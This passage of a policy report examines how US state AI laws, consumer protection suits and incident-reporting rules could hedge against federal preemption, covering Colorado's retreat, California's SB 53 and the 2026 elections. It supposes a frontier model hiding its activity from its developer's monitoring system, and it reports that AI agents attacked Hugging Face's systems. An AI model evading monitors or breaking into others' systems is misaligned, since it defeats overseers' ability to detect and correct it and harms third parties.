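In September James also asked AI workers to report dangerous or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. The portal partly makes up for the RAISE Act's lack of a whistleblower section, though it does not give employees new protection from dismissal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* adds that her office plans to use the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows victims of hacking to sue. New York could then enforce a federal law even if federal officials chose not to, but it would probably have to show that the state itself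 had suffered a loss.

### How good a hedge are these laws?

Consumer protection laws are harder to remove than the frontier AI laws. They already exist in every state, so states would not need to pass new ones after a federal reversal. Congress has also shown little interest in displacing them, since the House's 2025 moratorium and the FRONTIER Act both include exemptions for general laws. The FTC's proposed statement on state AI laws would not stop a state from suing over false claims about safety.

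Both parties use these laws. Of the first nine states to sue OpenAI, all but Arizona had Republican attorneys general. These Republicans sued without waiting for Congress or a president of their own party to act. Kris Kobach of Kansas said "We are not going to hold our breath" for a federal law, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. So support for this part of the hedge depends less on which party governs in Washington.

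In the model of the hedge, *s* is close to 1 and *q* is low, so the result depends mainly on *v*, the share of the federal protection that state law replaces. If *q* is 0.05 and *v* is 0.2, the average protection rises from 0.5 to about 0.6, roughly what a much weakened frontier law would provide. These numbers are again only illustrative, but there are good reasons to think *v* is low.

The main limitation is that attorneys general usually learn of a problem after someone has been hurt or a company has disclosed it. Consumer law doesn't require a developer to assess catastrophic risks, report incidents or tell anyone what it is training. Biden's order gave officials test results before anything had gone wrong. An attorney general can seek an injunction to prevent future harm, as Uthmeier did, but must know enough to persuade a judge that the danger is real.

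Many consumer statutes also require a connection to trade or commerce. A company that uses a dangerous model only for its own research may have no customers for it and make no public claims about it. California's broad statute and public nuisance law might still apply, but other states would have more difficulty bringing a case.

Developers have a fair complaint about this kind of enforcement, because an engineer cannot tell in advance from a word like "unfair" how to isolate a test or how many agents to monitor. OpenAI objects that California singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The eight states' demand about self-improving models is even harder to apply, because researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is aligned with human values. If a judge in one Florida county halted OpenAI's development on this basis, a rule that no legislature had written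 would affect people across the country. A statute that set out duties in advance for every large developer would be fairer and easier to follow.

Enforcement also depends on what each attorney general chooses to do with a limited staff. States can share the work, as the 42 did with their subpoena to OpenAI, but a complicated case can still be open when the official who brought it leaves office. Thirteen new attorneys general take office in January 2027, according to The Legal 500, and each can expand, settle or drop the cases they inherit.

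## How costly are differing state rules, and can states align them?

A company that sells AI throughout the United States may have to follow different rules in each state. Supporters of preemption most often argue that the burden of these differences outweighs the protection they provide, so one national rule should replace the state rules. This patchwork objection is much stronger against some state AI laws than others.

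The complaint about differing state rules is strongest for small companies. Suppose a ten-person company sells a friendly chatbot online. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs. New York's law on AI companions covers systems that, among other things, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions. A chatbot that never asks such questions could fall under California's law but not New York's. New York has since passed another chatbot law, which will restrict emotionally manipulative and sycophantic responses to minors from June 2027, according to The Paypers. The company would need legal advice on all three laws, which may cost it nearly as much as it would cost Google.

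A small company may stop serving a state rather than comply with its rules. Matt Schruers of CCIA, a technology trade group, raised this possibility at the December 2026 debate on preemption, as Keith reports. It has already happened with online safety laws. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi, saying its small team lacked the resources to comply with the state's age-verification law.

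CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) extends the argument to companies that use AI but don't develop it. It predicts that conflicting rules could prevent an employer's California and Texas offices from using the same tool to work together. It also warns that the risk of lawsuits in one state could spread nationwide if insurers refused to cover a product.

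R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* also warns that a few states could end up setting standards for the whole country. This concern partly weakens the patchwork objection, because a company that follows California's rule everywhere does not need to maintain fifty versions of its product.

### What the bill counts measure

State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, about 12 percent, according to CCIA. New York's legislators introduced 131 bills and enacted five, while Massachusetts considered 54 and passed none. Failed bills impose no duties, although companies do spend money fighting bills. CCIA opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but the governor signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast.

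Even the smaller number is a poor measure of the burden on developers. CCIA took its data from a National Conference of State Legislatures list last updated on 10 July 2025. No state had enacted a frontier AI law by then, so the 131 include none. CCIA also does not say how many of the 131 bind developers. The conference tracks many kinds of AI legislation, including a Montana law that mainly limits the government's power to restrict computing and a North Dakota law against stalking people with robots.

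The distribution across states is also unexpected. Texas enacted 12 of the laws, Utah and North Dakota 10 each, and Maryland and Montana 9 each, for a total of 50 of the 131. California enacted three.

Three state laws matter for frontier developers: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, concluded that the many conflicting rules some had feared had not arrived for frontier AI, because New York had copied so much of California's text. Illinois then did the same. CCIA had suggested that every state could plausibly pass two or three AI laws a year, each in conflict with at least one other state's. That may prove more accurate for chatbots or hiring software, where states have borrowed less from one another.

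### Where the $600 billion comes from

CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. It calculates the two parts of this total in different ways.

The smaller part, $39 billion, comes from cheaper federal contracts. CCIA expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over the decade. It assumes that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that preemption would increase the use of AI by 20 percent. Multiplying those figures gives a 3 percent gain, and 3 percent of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. The estimate also assumes that contractors would pass the whole gain on to the government in lower prices.

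The larger part, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. CCIA starts with a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise U.S. economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035, and assumes the government collects 17.3 percent of the added output in taxes. But in its table, CCIA attributes all of this growth to preemption. In effect, it assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years if state laws remained in force.

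The result changes greatly if both parts use the same assumption. Let *a* be the proportion by which preemption would increase the use of AI and the benefits from it. The savings in billions of dollars are then:

*(1,300 × 0.15 × a) + (561 × a) = 756 × a*

If preemption increased the use of AI by 20 percent, as CCIA supposes, the savings would be about $151 billion over ten years, a quarter of the published estimate of $600 billion. Reaching $600 billion would require a 79 percent increase. CCIA cites no study for the 20 percent figure. If the increase were only 2 percent, the savings would be about $15 billion.

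The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Six months earlier, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), by the same economist, put the savings at up to $269 billion. That paper assumed a larger productivity gain, so its contract savings were higher than the later version's, at $65 billion. But it held AI's yearly contribution to the economy constant, which put the tax revenue at $204 billion. The later version assumes that contribution grows each year, which raises the tax revenue to $561 billion.

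Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA's estimate is not independent, and CFO Dive points out that CCIA lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Penn Wharton's forecast is independent of CCIA, but it covers the effect of AI, not of preemption. A better estimate would measure what companies spend on compliance, or compare AI use in states with and without AI laws. It would also have to subtract the value of any harm the laws prevent, which CCIA leaves out.

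### Duplication and conflict

Two laws duplicate each other when a company can obey both by doing similar work twice, which wastes money. They conflict when obeying one means breaking the other, and a conflict can force a company to leave a state.

Registration is a clear case of duplication. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must give New York and Illinois nearly the same information about its offices, owners and contacts, and renew it on a different schedule in each state.

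In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring curved mudguards on trucks as an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck could not legally drive from one state into the other without changing its mudguards, which could take hours. Courts can therefore remove some of the worst conflicts between state rules without any action by Congress.

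Schruers's example of a conflict in online safety is less clear. He cited requirements to verify users' ages alongside limits on collecting or keeping the personal information needed to do so. A company can often satisfy both by checking an identity document and then deleting it. Texas's 2023 law on pornographic websites, for example, requires an age check but forbids the site to retain identifying information. This still burdens the company, which loses a record that could help prove it made the check.

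The three frontier AI laws have no obvious conflict like the one over mudguards. A company can generally comply with all of them by following the strictest version of each duty. Illinois, for instance, requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable. California and New York neither require nor forbid this, so a company can use the same file in all three states.

However, even closely copied laws leave lawyers with questions. Illinois does not count giving a new model to university scientists mainly for research as deploying it. California and New York make exceptions only for developing or evaluating a model, so a company that did this might owe a transparency report there. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that such differences between laws with nearly the same aims bring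 "more friction, not more coherence". The cost of this friction depends on how much extra work the differences cause.

### One incident in three states

A hypothetical large frontier developer in San Francisco sells its model in every state. At 10 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March 2027, its engineers find signs in the logs that the model hid its activity from the company's monitoring system. This happened in ordinary use, not in a test designed to provoke it, and it suggests a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody has been hurt. On Monday 8 March, an internal investigation confirms that the model hid its activity.

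This is a critical safety incident under all three laws, which use the same definition.

| State | Who must receive the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | 17 March if the company "discovered" the incident on 2 March, or 23 March if it did so on 8 March |
| New York | DIGIT, the AI office in the Department of Financial Services | 10 a.m. on Friday 5 March |
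| Illinois | The emergency management agency and the attorney general | 10 a.m. on Friday 5 March |

The 72-hour periods in New York and Illinois run from 2 March, because the company already has good reason from its logs to believe an incident has occurred. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, and the legislature did not define discovery.

If the incident also posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours from discovering that risk to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. All three states word this duty almost identically, so one call might satisfy them all. The company would still have to file the other reports.

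The company therefore sends four reports, but it only has to write one. Each state will ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. If the company files the same document everywhere by Friday morning, it meets every deadline, and it can amend the report later. Compared with a single national system, this adds perhaps a few hours of work, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

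Missing the deadlines would cost more. Each of the three states can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, so one unreported incident could bring penalties of up to $3 million, and a company could fairly object to paying three times for one failure. For a later violation, the combined maximum rises to $7 million because New York and Illinois can then seek $3 million each.

Separate reporting also makes it harder for the public to know how many incidents occurred. All three states keep the reports confidential and will publish only anonymized totals, California and New York in January 2028 and Illinois by January 2029. A researcher who added up the three totals could count this one incident three times.

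New York's legislators deliberately departed from California's reporting rule because they thought it was too slow. Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and its requirement that an incident had definitely occurred, but the legislators insisted on 72 hours and a reasonable belief that one had, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). In practice, California's extra time is nearly useless to any developer that must also report to New York.

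### How states could align their rules

So far the states have aligned their frontier AI laws mainly by copying one another. Springfield Business Journal describes Illinois's law as part of a push for a national framework led by the states. But the laws can still diverge, because DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation and nothing obliges California or Illinois to adopt them.

A simple amendment letting states accept each other's incident reports would remove much of the duplication. Each state can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own, but none accepts a report made to another state. If California and Illinois accepted a copy of the report made to New York, the company in the example could file once.

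The federal government could also help without preempting state laws. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that a federal agency could issue nonbinding guidance on reporting, and states could accept compliance with it as meeting their own reporting rules. Illinois would be harder to satisfy because it also requires independent audits. Hung (2026) proposes a more formal arrangement, in which the federal government sets benchmarks and rewards states for adopting model laws. This would suit a cooperative administration, but its weakness as a hedge is that a hostile one could withdraw the rewards or change the benchmarks.

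States can coordinate without federal help, but legislators who share a common draft cannot make their colleagues or governors accept it. A bipartisan working group led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney brought together more than 200 lawmakers from over 45 states to compare ideas on AI. Members then introduced similar bills against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed one in 2024, Virginia's governor vetoed another in 2025, and Texas enacted a much narrower law.

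Uniform laws have a similar problem. The Uniform Law Commission, whose members the states appoint, drafts statutes for every state to adopt. Its greatest success, the Uniform Commercial Code, governs sales and other business transactions almost everywhere, but took about fifteen years to spread from the first state to 49, which is too slow for frontier AI. By 2025 no state had enacted the commission's 2021 model law on personal data, while about twenty had passed other privacy laws.

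An interstate compact is a binding agreement that each member state enacts as law. More than 40 states belong to an insurance compact, which lets a company sell a life insurance product in all of them once a single commission approves it. A similar body could receive AI incident reports and employ experts whom no single state could afford. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts, but the Supreme Court has applied this requirement only to compacts that might increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. Opponents would surely argue that an AI compact falls into this category. Compacts are also hard to update because members must agree on any changes.

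Technical standards may make state audit rules easier to align. Schruers suggested that lawmakers first decide what an AI audit should measure, and that they draw on standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. If California required audits and accepted the same standard as Illinois, one audit could serve both states.

### Sharing safety reports between states

States could also share the reports they already collect. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York is well placed to try this because DIGIT belongs to the department that supervises its banks.

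Narayan supports sharing because some of the most serious risks may appear before a model is released. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were instances of an unreleased OpenAI research model, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test. People who read only the company's public documents would learn little about such a model.

New York has the broadest legal power to share information. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets DIGIT send incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments to "other governmental entities". California officials may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", according to the text on CounselStack. The last phrase may not include agencies in other states, and the clause does not mention internal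 risk summaries. Illinois's clause is similarly narrow.

Sharing incident information between states would strengthen the hedge. If a court blocked SB 53, California could still learn about incidents from New York. Attorneys general in states with only consumer protection law now tend to hear of a danger after someone has been hurt. With sharing, they could hear of it early enough to seek an injunction.

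Confidentiality is the main difficulty in sharing reports between states. New York exempts the reports it shares from its own public records law, but it cannot exempt them from Ohio's. An Ohio newspaper might be able to obtain a report that New York had kept secret, unless Ohio law already protected it. Each additional recipient also gives hackers another target. Officials also need the skill to use the reports, and Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither California's nor New York's law explains how to analyze them.

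### What identical laws lose

Identical laws are cheaper to follow, but they also share mistakes. New York and Illinois both copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so if a frontier model's weights were stolen and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft in any of the three states.

Suppose each legislature had a 40 percent chance of overlooking a particular danger. If three legislatures drafted separately, the chance that all of them missed it would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 percent. If two copied the first, the chance would remain 40 percent. Real legislatures consult many of the same experts, so separate drafting would still reduce the risk, but by less than this.

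Copying also helps opponents in court, because a First Amendment ruling against SB 53's framework requirement would give them an argument against the nearly identical wording in New York and Illinois.

But when state laws match, companies have less reason to ask Congress for a federal ceiling. Phillips-Robins and Singer took New York's shift toward California's text as a sign that many companies would not lobby hard against such rules. In the hedge model, copying another state's law probably lowers *q*, the chance that the federal government blocks a state law, but it can also lower *v*, the share of the lost protection that the law replaces.

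States can reduce this tension by standardizing the paperwork while letting the duties vary. They could agree on one form, one deadline and one set of definitions for which companies the laws cover, since differences in these add expense without protecting anyone. One state could then add the theft of model weights to its list of reportable events. Developers would have one more event to watch for, and if that state shared its reports, officials elsewhere would learn of the theft too. But a company facing fifteen different lists would have good reason to ask Congress for a single one.

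## How stable is AI policy within the states?

A state can weaken its own AI law even if Congress and the courts leave that law alone. In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems. The state postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it with a weaker one in 2026, before the original had taken effect. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature throughout, so a change of party cannot explain why the law was weakened.

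### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado's SB 24-205 required developers of "high-risk" AI systems, and the businesses that used them ("deployers"), to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing. *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) lists the steps that would create a presumption of reasonable care. A developer had to give its customers enough documentation to assess the system, publish a summary of its high-risk products, and tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning that one had probably caused discrimination. A deployer had to run a risk management program, assess the system's impact, and review the system every year. It also had to tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision about them, let them correct wrong data, and offer an appeal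 to a human where that was feasible.

Governor Jared Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed Colorado's AI regulation bill on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". In his signing letter, quoted in The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, he criticized its "complex compliance regime" and warned that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation. The attorney general's office, by contrast, had testified that the bill contained too few guardrails. The sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had designed the bill to match one in Connecticut, but Connecticut's governor threatened to veto his state's version shortly before Colorado's final votes, leaving Colorado to act alone.

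The act's start date of 1 February 2026 gave opponents more than 20 months to change it. Almost immediately, Polis, Rodriguez and Attorney General Phil Weiser promised in a joint letter to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). Legislators couldn't agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. Polis then added the act to the agenda of an August special session he had called mainly to close a $750 million budget gap. Negotiators reached a tentative deal but lost it the next day, mostly over how far companies should be liable when their AI discriminates (The Colorado Sun, 2025). Rodriguez gave up on a rewrite and moved the start date to 30 June 2026.

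A working group of officials, legislators and interest groups proposed a new framework on 17 March 2026, and the resulting bill, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6 in less than two weeks, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 act will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The replacement law covers technology that "materially influences" decisions on similar subjects. The table compares the two laws. Its information on the new one comes from the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189 Fiscal Note* (2026).

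| Protection in the 2024 act | Under the 2026 replacement |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Lost, though older anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management program and impact assessments | Lost |
| Annual review of each system | Lost |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Lost |
| Public summaries of high-risk systems | Lost |
| Technical documentation from developer to deployer | Kept |
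| Notice to people that AI helps make the decision | Kept |
| Correction of wrong data, and human review | Kept |
| Penalties of up to $20,000 per violation | Kept, but until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix the violation first |

The new law also requires deployers to explain their use of AI within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, and requires companies to keep records for three years. Holland & Knight (2026) note that it voids contract clauses that would protect a company from paying for its own discrimination. The law makes special allowances for insurers, lenders, schools and health care businesses that already follow other rules.

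Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group. The 2024 act would have required the landlord to check for this pattern when assessing and reviewing the software. The replacement lets each rejected applicant learn that software was involved and ask a person to reconsider. But applicants see only their own decisions, so they may be unable to detect discrimination that is visible only across hundreds of cases.

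### Why Colorado retreated

Colorado began to retreat from its AI act before the lawsuit and the federal pressure. The state's leaders promised to revise the act while Biden was still president. The working group first met in the fall of 2025, before Trump's December order against state AI laws, and published its proposal about three weeks before xAI sued. The suit probably made legislators more anxious to pass a bill before 30 June.

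The federal court's order of 27 April may matter more for the law replacing Colorado's 2024 AI act than for the act itself. Colorado Legislative Council Staff report that the order stops Attorney General Phil Weiser from enforcing the 2024 act "or any legislation amending" it. The order lasts until he has finished writing rules and the court has ruled in xAI's case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) therefore warns that the new law may miss its start date of 1 January 2027.

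Cost was a real concern, though the state's share was small. Colorado's budget director estimated that the state would have to spend $2.5 million to $5 million a year to implement the 2024 act, and Polis put the figure as high as $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Even $6 million was less than 1 percent of the budget gap that prompted the special session. The expense was unexpected. The legislature's analysts had budgeted nothing for it in 2024 because they assumed the act would not apply to the state's existing computer systems, but software companies then built generative AI into ordinary office products. These estimates exclude private companies' costs, which may have been much larger.

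Lobbying is a stronger explanation. In a speech at the end of the special session, State Senator Julie Gonzales, a Denver Democrat, criticized the technology industry's intense lobbying, The Colorado Sun reported. Rodriguez told fellow legislators that his act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies were spending on AI policy (Woodruff, 2026, *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*). As the act's sponsor, he has an obvious reason to blame his opponents' money before his own drafting, but the August deal supports his account because it collapsed over liability, which the technology companies most wanted to limit.

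Officials were also unusually receptive to lobbyists. Within a month of the signing, Governor Polis, the sponsor and the official in charge of enforcement had all agreed to change the act, and after that no one with power over it defended the original text. Industry lobbying and Polis's doubts probably did most to undo the act, while the lawsuit and Trump's order affected the timing.

Colorado's weaker replacement for its 2024 AI act may prove more durable than the original. It passed with much larger majorities than the 2024 act, which passed by 28–7 and 41–22. The Colorado Technology Association, a trade group, and an alliance of labor and consumer organizations both welcomed the new version. State Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it as better than nothing, but he promised to reopen the debate and wants consumers to be able to sue. His party now has more power to help him, because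 Democrats won supermajorities in both Colorado chambers in November 2026, according to Blaze News' *Democrats' state-level takeover is staggering* (2026).

### Was the veto of SB 1047 a reversal?

Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 blocked new rules but did not end any existing protection. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026 they would also have needed an outside audit every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and they would have faced clearer liability if a model did damage. CalMatters reported that the bill divided Silicon Valley and that several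 of the largest developers fiercely opposed it.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Jefferson Public Radio's *California regulated Big Tech, but just barely* (2025) also attributes the veto to fear that the bill would stifle the state's AI industry.

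SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, suggests that this fear mattered more to him than his objection about size. The law kept the computing threshold he had criticized and added a revenue threshold that exempts small companies from its main duties, even if their models are dangerous. It differed from SB 1047 mostly in requiring much less of developers.

By September 2026 Newsom was asking state agencies how to require the outside evaluations and "kill switch" that he had rejected two years earlier. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon recalled that in 2024 nobody could mention AI's risks without adding something about curing cancer, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to Newsom's new AI safety guidelines* (2026). Newsom also changed course on chatbots for children. In October 2025 he vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred minors' access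 to companion chatbots foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm and similar conduct. The following September he signed SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

The veto of SB 1047 therefore looks more like a delay than a reversal, but the delay came when the hedge was needed. On California's usual timetable, the bill would have taken effect on 1 January 2025, 19 days before Trump revoked the reporting duty Biden had imposed on developers. With the bill vetoed, developers then had no comparable duty anywhere in the country until SB 53 took effect in 2026.

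A stronger law might also have provoked a lawsuit or a more determined effort in Congress to preempt it, whereas the milder SB 53 gave New York and Illinois a text they could copy. But nobody planned for California to start with a mild law and adopt stricter rules later. Newsom returned to stricter rules after AI agents attacked other companies' systems and alarmed the public. Without those incidents, California might have stopped at SB 53.

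### How a law can weaken without repeal

The simplest way for legislators to pull back from an AI law is to postpone it, because they don't have to defend a change in substance. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* describes how Rodriguez replaced a 13-page rewrite of Colorado's act with an instruction to change one date wherever it appeared. New York also delayed the start of its RAISE Act by more than nine months. It used a second method as well, removing the act's ban on releasing dangerous models while keeping the act's name.

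A legislature can also leave a law intact but provide little money to enforce it. Colorado gave its attorney general $46,190 for the new AI law, enough for 40 percent of one lawyer's time for a year. That lawyer will help write the rules. Colorado Legislative Council Staff expect the office to handle later complaints with its existing resources, so AI cases will compete for those resources with other complaints about deceptive business practices. New York's AI office is at less risk of underfunding because developers' fees will pay for it.

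Even a well-funded attorney general may choose not to act. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce Colorado's original act in the summer of 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. He had good reasons, including the court order and the act's coming replacement, but another attorney general could do the same out of sympathy for the industry. Both Colorado laws leave enforcement to that office alone. Letting consumers sue, as Mabrey proposes, would reduce the dependence on one official but increase the liability that companies fought hardest to avoid.

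Frontier AI laws are especially vulnerable to a governor who vetoes updates. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, SB 53 would not cover a company that trained only such models unless the legislature lowered the law's computing threshold. A governor could veto that bill while publicly supporting SB 53. In the model of the hedge, this loss of coverage lowers *v*, the share of the lost federal protection that state law replaces, even though a list of state laws would be unchanged.

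### Lobbying and election money

These weaknesses matter more because the same companies put pressure on many states at once. *California backs down on AI laws* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that technology companies spent millions on lobbying in California in 2025 and threatened to move elsewhere. They can make the same threat in any state that wants their jobs.

California also depends on the industry for revenue. Walters (2026), in *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA*, explains that the state hopes to close its budget deficit partly by taxing people who have grown rich from AI stocks. The legislature's budget analyst, Gabe Petek, has warned of "severe budget shortfalls" if the boom turns out to be a bubble. A crash would leave less money for enforcement and might make legislators more reluctant to burden the surviving companies.

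Companies have spent heavily on elections too. The political committee Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates in both parties and wants national rules instead of differing state ones. Meta created its own committees to influence state races. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

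Democrats spent more than $100 million before the November 2026 election on ads portraying Republicans as too accommodating to AI companies, Walters reports. They then won both chambers of Congress and many state offices. Many voters told pollsters that AI had influenced their choice, but the ads may have had little effect on the result. Chaz Nuttycombe of State Navigate, a nonprofit that tracks state elections, attributed 80 to 85 percent of the Democratic wave to the economy and dissatisfaction with Trump, according to Blaze News. Leading the Future backs candidates in both parties, so the Democratic victory was not necessarily a defeat for it.

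Some developers have become more favorable to state regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that frontier AI safety was a federal matter. *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports that two years later both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed California's new laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Anthropic had been more open to SB 1047, concluding after amendments that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic now backs a Massachusetts bill that would require independent evaluations of models every four months, while OpenAI supports a narrower version.

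OpenAI's support makes new state laws easier to pass, but it may not last. The company changed its position while it was under investigation and the public was alarmed, and it could change again if rules become expensive or attention moves elsewhere. OpenAI also doesn't speak for the whole industry, and trade groups still oppose many of the same bills.

### The state elections of November 2026

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained six governorships, in Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Nevada, Ohio and Texas, for a total of 30. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrats capture governorships in Texas and other GOP-controlled states* (2026), the party will govern all of the twelve most populous states except Florida. It also took full control of six more state governments.

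The attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas changed from Republican to Democratic. Alaska's will change too, because its governor appoints the attorney general. About seven in ten Americans will then live in a state with a Democratic attorney general, according to NPR's *New wave of Democratic attorneys general may reshape the justice system* (2026).

Iowa and Kansas will be an early test of whether enforcement continues after a change of party. Their Republican attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and their Democratic successors will decide whether to continue the suits. Attorneys general of both parties have brought such suits, so the change of party alone is little reason to expect the successors to drop them.

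The results probably make new state AI laws more likely while Trump is president, because Democrats have a political reason to fill gaps he leaves. They may feel less urgency if a Democrat wins the White House in 2028. Lau and colleagues note that many of the winning party's candidates promised action on data centers and digital surveillance, which doesn't commit them to regulating catastrophic risk. Colorado's Democrats also weakened their own law even though Republicans couldn't force them to.

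California's next governor matters most, because SB 53 is the only frontier AI law already in force. In September, CalMatters asked Xavier Becerra whether he would carry out Newsom's recommendations on outside monitoring and kill switches. His spokesperson promised "firm guardrails" and active enforcement of existing laws but would not commit him to either measure. By late November, Becerra, then governor-elect, was promising quick action on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

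California's labor federation and its Chamber of Commerce both endorsed Becerra, although they disagreed over SB 947, a bill to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Encode AI, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, donated to his campaign. He also needs the AI industry's tax revenue to balance his first budget. Newsom has said he is willing to call a special legislative session on AI before he leaves office, which could settle some AI policy questions before Becerra has to.

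### How often have states tightened and loosened their rules?

From May 2024 to September 2026, governors signed at least eight laws that added rules on AI safety or on automated decisions about people. These were Colorado's original act, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and five California laws: SB 53, SB 813, AB 1405, SB 1119 and SB 947. They also signed three laws that loosened such rules: one that postponed Colorado's act, one that replaced it and one that amended the RAISE Act.

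The count makes state policy look steadier than it is. It gives a law that regulates auditors the same weight as the loss of Colorado's main duties. It also leaves out bills that died, such as Utah's HB 286, and those that governors vetoed. Legislators do much of the weakening before a bill reaches the governor. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's six 2025 bills on pricing algorithms shrank to one law, and that disclosure rules for data centers' water and power use failed.

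Each of the three retreats came before the law it weakened had taken effect. No state has yet loosened a frontier AI law that was already in force, but that record covers only one law, SB 53, over less than a year. Still, there is good reason to expect that laws are less likely to be weakened once they take effect, because companies have by then paid for most of the work of complying and can no longer avoid that expense by winning a delay.

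New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's audit requirement starts a year later, almost 18 months after Governor Pritzker signed the bill. That gives opponents almost as long to change it as opponents of Colorado's 2024 act had.

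## What can state law not do, even while it is in force?

Even if every state kept and fully enforced its AI laws, large parts of AI policy would still depend on the federal government. The Constitution denies states some powers, such as control over chip exports. States have also declined to use some powers they have. SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and California officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

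### Powers only the federal government has

In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a rule that limited exports of advanced AI chips and required licenses to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. California could not bring the rule back, even though the chip designer Nvidia is based there. Congress controls foreign commerce and has given the president authority over exports. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business with Burma when they bid for state contracts, because it interfered with sanctions that Congress had put under the president's control. A state ban on selling chips to China would interfere with federal authority much more than the Massachusetts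 law did.

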